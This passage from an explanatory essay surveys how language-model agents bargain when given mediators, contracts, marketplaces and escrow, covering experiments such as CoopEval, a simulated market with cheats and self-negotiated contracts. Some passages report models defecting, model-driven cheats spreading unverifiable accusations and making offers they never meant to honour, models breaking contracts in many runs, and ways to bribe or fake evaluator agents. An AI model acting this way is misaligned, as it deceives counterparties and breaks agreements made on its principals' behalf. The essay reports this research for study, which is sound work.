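Yudkowsky had also suggested a procedure for agents with different ideas of fairness. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, then lists others that are progressively worse for both, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other side instead of 100 each. The two lists should meet at an outcome that avoids a fight, and neither side gains by asking for more. DiGiovanni agreed that this works if both sides take part. But an agent that expects its opponent to back down may refuse, because this procedure, like other milder fallbacks, can lead the opponent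 to demand more. The opponent can promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the fallback were a fight.

DiGiovanni still expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. He thought the remaining risk justified technical work. In his *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, he favours milder fallbacks because the two sides can adopt them without agreeing on what is fair.

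## How do today's AI agents behave when given such institutions?

Yudkowsky and his critics were arguing about agents that reason far better than people do. Most AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate today are language models. Researchers have begun to give them mediators, contracts and marketplaces and observe how they behave. Most models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

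### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games against one another and told each model to maximise its own points. In every game, all players do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does, but selfish reasoning leads them to defect. One is the prisoner's dilemma. In another, three players choose whether to pay into a fund that benefits them all. In the third, an investor must trust a partner to share the profits, and in the fourth, two sellers keep undercutting each other.

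With nothing to support cooperation, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four mechanisms:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and remember recent moves.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see each new partner's recent record.
- Mediation: players may hand their choice to a mediator, here a third party that acts by a rule known in advance, not a neutral who helps them talk.
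- Contracts: players agree to pay each other amounts that depend on what they do.

In the table, 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Average across all six models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
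| Reputation, with records of the partner's past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models had to design the mediator themselves, in four steps:

1. Each player proposes a rule for the mediator.
2. The players vote for every proposal they approve of. The one with the most votes wins, and chance breaks ties.
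3. Knowing the winning rule, each player either delegates its move or plays for itself.
4. The mediator sees who has delegated and moves on their behalf.

A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. In this version of the game, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. The table shows player A's points under the rule.

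| | B delegates | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A cooperates directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A defects directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than the alternatives, and it is better if B delegates too. It works as a conditional commitment because the mediator cooperates on A's behalf only if B has also delegated.

A contract can achieve the same result with payments. Suppose each player who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. A player then ends up with 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

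Contracts did better than mediators at first, mainly because the weaker models used mediators badly. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate when they should have. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which move was best but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It averaged 0.24 with a mediator, compared with about 0.86 for the two versions of Google's Gemini. Once the more successful models had spread through the simulated population, mediators and contracts did equally well.

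These games have an outcome that everyone prefers to mutual defection, so the players mostly need a safe way to reach it. Disputes over how to split the gains are harder to resolve. In the car sale, the seller might propose a mediator that trades at $9,500 and the buyer one that trades at $6,500. If each votes only for its own proposal, one is chosen at random, and the party whose proposal loses still gains $500 by delegating. The random tie-break is a fallback, but it fails if the seller has already bound itself elsewhere to refuse anything below $9,500. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment couldn't make such outside commitments. Unlike players in program games, they also couldn't read each other's code.

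### A marketplace with cheats

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested similar institutions in a simulated market with 18 agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3, over 200 rounds. Each agent could make one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore made a net gain of 4. An agent could also take a partner's goods and send nothing back.

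After round 50, Ng and Shen added four agents that always cheated. They added four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. They ran the market under eight conditions, all of which let agents send messages. The table shows the average total utility of an honest agent over all 200 rounds.

| Condition | Utility |
|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and seek new ones | 1,352 |
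| Regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

The agents first proposed designs for the mediator and voted on them. In each trade, each side then chose whether to delegate to it. If both did, the mediator followed the winning design, which could require it to carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference between unequal quantities or cancel. Neither side could then take the other's goods without delivering its own. This was in effect free escrow, and agents used it for 57.8 per cent of their trades.

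The agents completed 8,330 trades with the mediator available and only 2,717 with contracts. With messages only, they made 12,563 trades but still earned less than with the mediator, probably because cheating spoiled some of those trades.

Contracts were the best mechanism in Tewolde and colleagues' games but did worse in this marketplace than messages alone. One reason is that the games were simpler. The players agreed on one contract, made one move each, and the payments followed automatically. In the marketplace, each deal needed its own contract, which could fail at several stages. Agents drew up 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due, so about 54 per cent of the contracts drawn up led to delivery.

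Traders in the marketplace also had a much better alternative to a contract than the players in Tewolde and colleagues' games, who got almost nothing without one. The traders could keep dealing with neighbours who had treated them well, so an honest agent had little reason to accept a contract's extra steps and risk of a penalty.

That penalty may have been too small for large deals. An agent lost 6 for breaking a contract, but could gain about 9 by holding back three units and swapping them elsewhere. As in Bracht and Feltovich's experiment with deposits, a penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating to deter it.

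The adjudicator was the closest this market had to arbitration. A victim could pay 1 to file a complaint, which the adjudicator checked against a public record of trades. A guilty agent lost 5 and the victim received 3, while an agent that filed a false complaint lost another 2. Ng and Shen report that the fee and the possible fine discouraged agents from filing complaints, although the public record should have made a true complaint fairly safe. The adjudicator only punished cheating, whereas an arbitrator in a pay dispute decides how the two parties should divide a gain.

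Ng and Shen then tried to disrupt the market that used the mediator by replacing the simple cheats with ones that ran on the same language model as the honest agents. They wrote six versions of the cheats' instructions. In the strongest attack, the cheats mentioned real trades, added accusations that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else, and made tempting offers that they didn't intend to honour. Honest agents lost 13.3 per cent of their utility but still came out ahead in every round. Although the mediator could guarantee delivery, it couldn't make honest agents willing to deal with partners they had come to distrust, and trade among them fell by 28.5 per cent in the first 50 rounds of the attack.

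Each of these results comes from a single run. The first attack raised honest agents' utility by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen think the clumsy attackers brought in extra trade, but the increase could also have been due to chance. The mediator's lead over the next-best mechanism is only 15 per cent, so the ranking at the top is uncertain.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each pays a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points, and each leftover chip is worth 5. In the main version, players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing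 forces them to keep their word. Each of six language models played against a copy of itself. Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises on average.

The players could also negotiate a binding contract before the first move. A formal contract lists particular squares and who will provide the chips for each, and the game then transfers those chips automatically. A natural-language contract is the players' conversation itself. At every move, another language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agreement covers that move.

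| Contract | Games in which both players finished, on boards where each needs the other |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Formal | 79% |
| Natural-language | 46% |

Neither bad enforcement nor smaller agreements explain the poor result for natural-language contracts. The judge made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, and both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game.

But the two players needed help with four squares in all, so they usually had to make further deals during the game. Players with formal contracts agreed on an average of 1.4 further exchanges per game, compared with 0.7 for those with natural-language contracts. When they declined to trade, players with natural-language contracts cited the contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those with formal ones. The players with natural-language contracts seem to have relied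 too heavily on an agreement that covered only part of what they needed.

On other boards, one player could finish alone with 70 points, while the other would score nothing without help. Formal contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger player's.

Both players could have gained from a trade. Suppose the weaker player needs one chip and gives 10 points for it. The stronger player gives up a chip worth 5 points and finishes with 75 points instead of 70, while the weaker player gets 65 instead of nothing. Wyse and colleagues offered a contract for making such trades, but both players scored more than they could have alone in only 10 per cent of these games. The models signed contracts readily but were poor at finding terms that gave the stronger side a reason to sign.

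### The pressure to go first

In the same experiment, the player with red chips always opened the negotiation. When the contract was about points, that player got around 60 per cent of the points, even on boards where the two sides were equally strong. Contracts about squares were close to even, perhaps because swapping one square for another is an obvious stopping point.

Price negotiations show a similar pattern. When language models haggled over a camera in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower if the buyer made the first offer. Going first has much less effect on whether agents reach a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents negotiating supply contracts agreed 98.4 per cent of the time when the buyer opened and 99.4 per cent when the seller did. But they took about three rounds on average, while ideally rational bargainers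 would have needed one or two. After allowing for losses from delay, the agents kept only about two thirds of the possible gain.

An opening offer is much weaker than a commitment because the agent can still change it. These results suggest that the first figure influences what follows, as it does among people. They do not suggest that AI agents have begun racing each other to lock in demands.

Sellers competing for the same customer may also race to make the first proposal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI assistants bought meals and building work from AI agents representing businesses. The assistants chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and some always accepted it without waiting for another. They rarely chose the third. The model that spread its choices most evenly,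 picking the first proposal 60 per cent of the time, chose the third 13 per cent of the time.

Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more by answering faster than by improving what they sell. Faster businesses have an advantage, as on a stock exchange, because the market handles messages in order of arrival. An assistant could remove much of this advantage by collecting proposals until a deadline, as a batch auction does, but only if it then actually compared them.

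Hiding information can protect a weaker bargainer. Wyse and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on boards where one player needed help and the other didn't. In contracts about points, the stronger player secured a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and 5.1 when they couldn't.

Experiments with sealed offers between AI agents have mostly used auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that changing the auction format affects language models in the same direction as it affects people. But agents that bid repeatedly can learn to exploit one another. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated neighbours trading electricity in a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers submit prices. When language models did all the bidding,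 sellers pushed prices above the level theory predicts, and the sellers' share of the gains was still growing when the experiment ended.

Stronger models don't remove the problem of private values either. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that even the best agents missed some of the possible gains from trade, and related this to Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. None of these results shows whether AI agents would concede more in a settlement escrow, where a failed offer stays secret.

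### When nobody enforces the deal

The formal contracts and mediators in these experiments work partly because the experimenters' software carries them out. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models without that protection. The models negotiated a catering contract that ran for several weeks, with uncertain prices and some spoiled food, and then had to decide for themselves whether to pay and deliver as agreed.

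The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of runs against partners who kept it, depending on the model and the conditions. They still broke it when it was easy to keep. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to cheat or gave them institutional incentives to comply, the rate fell to 2.8 to 13.1 per cent, and the agents also earned significantly less.

Some payment systems for AI agents already include escrow. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in commerce between AI agents, describes a payment protocol called AP2 that can lock a buyer's money in a program until both sides confirm the deal. Another system, from Virtuals Protocol, lets a separate AI agent judge the work before it releases the money. Everyone then has to trust this evaluator, but a seller could bribe it, secretly run it, or flood the system with fake evaluators in the hope that one is chosen. The marketplace experiment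 avoided this problem because its mediator was part of the simulation and no agent could corrupt it.

### Who chooses the agents?

An owner may profit from an agent that breaks its contracts, at least until others refuse to deal with it. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that mediation should therefore begin earlier, when owners decide which agents to use. They use "mediator" to mean anyone who can improve the result by changing the available choices, payments or information, not just a third party to which players delegate their moves.

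In the example, two owners each pick an expensive or a cheap model to negotiate a contract. The second owner can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which helps that owner win a larger share. The table compares the owners' payoffs.

| What the owners use | First owner | Second owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models and the price tool, which is what they choose if left alone | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
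| Expensive models and no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, after the platform bans the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both owners would be slightly better off with expensive models and no tool, but each gains by switching to something else. A ban on the tool raises the total but leaves the second owner a little worse off, so that owner has no reason to accept it without compensation.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied the idea to records of bargaining between 13 older language models, in which the two sides took turns making offers. They calculated which models two self-interested owners would choose and how a platform could change that choice. Limiting both owners to Google's Gemini models, apart from one outdated version, would raise the combined payoff by about 11 per cent. The platform could instead recommend a model to each owner and pay them vouchers only if both followed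 the recommendations. This would raise the combined payoff by about 30 per cent, and the vouchers would cost about 10 per cent of the original combined payoff.

These are calculations from past games, and they assume that owners know how well each pair of models performs and choose accordingly. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention can discourage innovation and may hurt a party who did well without it. A platform that also sells models has its own interest in which ones its customers use. Even a well-meaning platform could choose badly. If it had left the outdated Gemini model on the list, both owners might have settled on it, and their combined payoff would have been lower than with no restriction.
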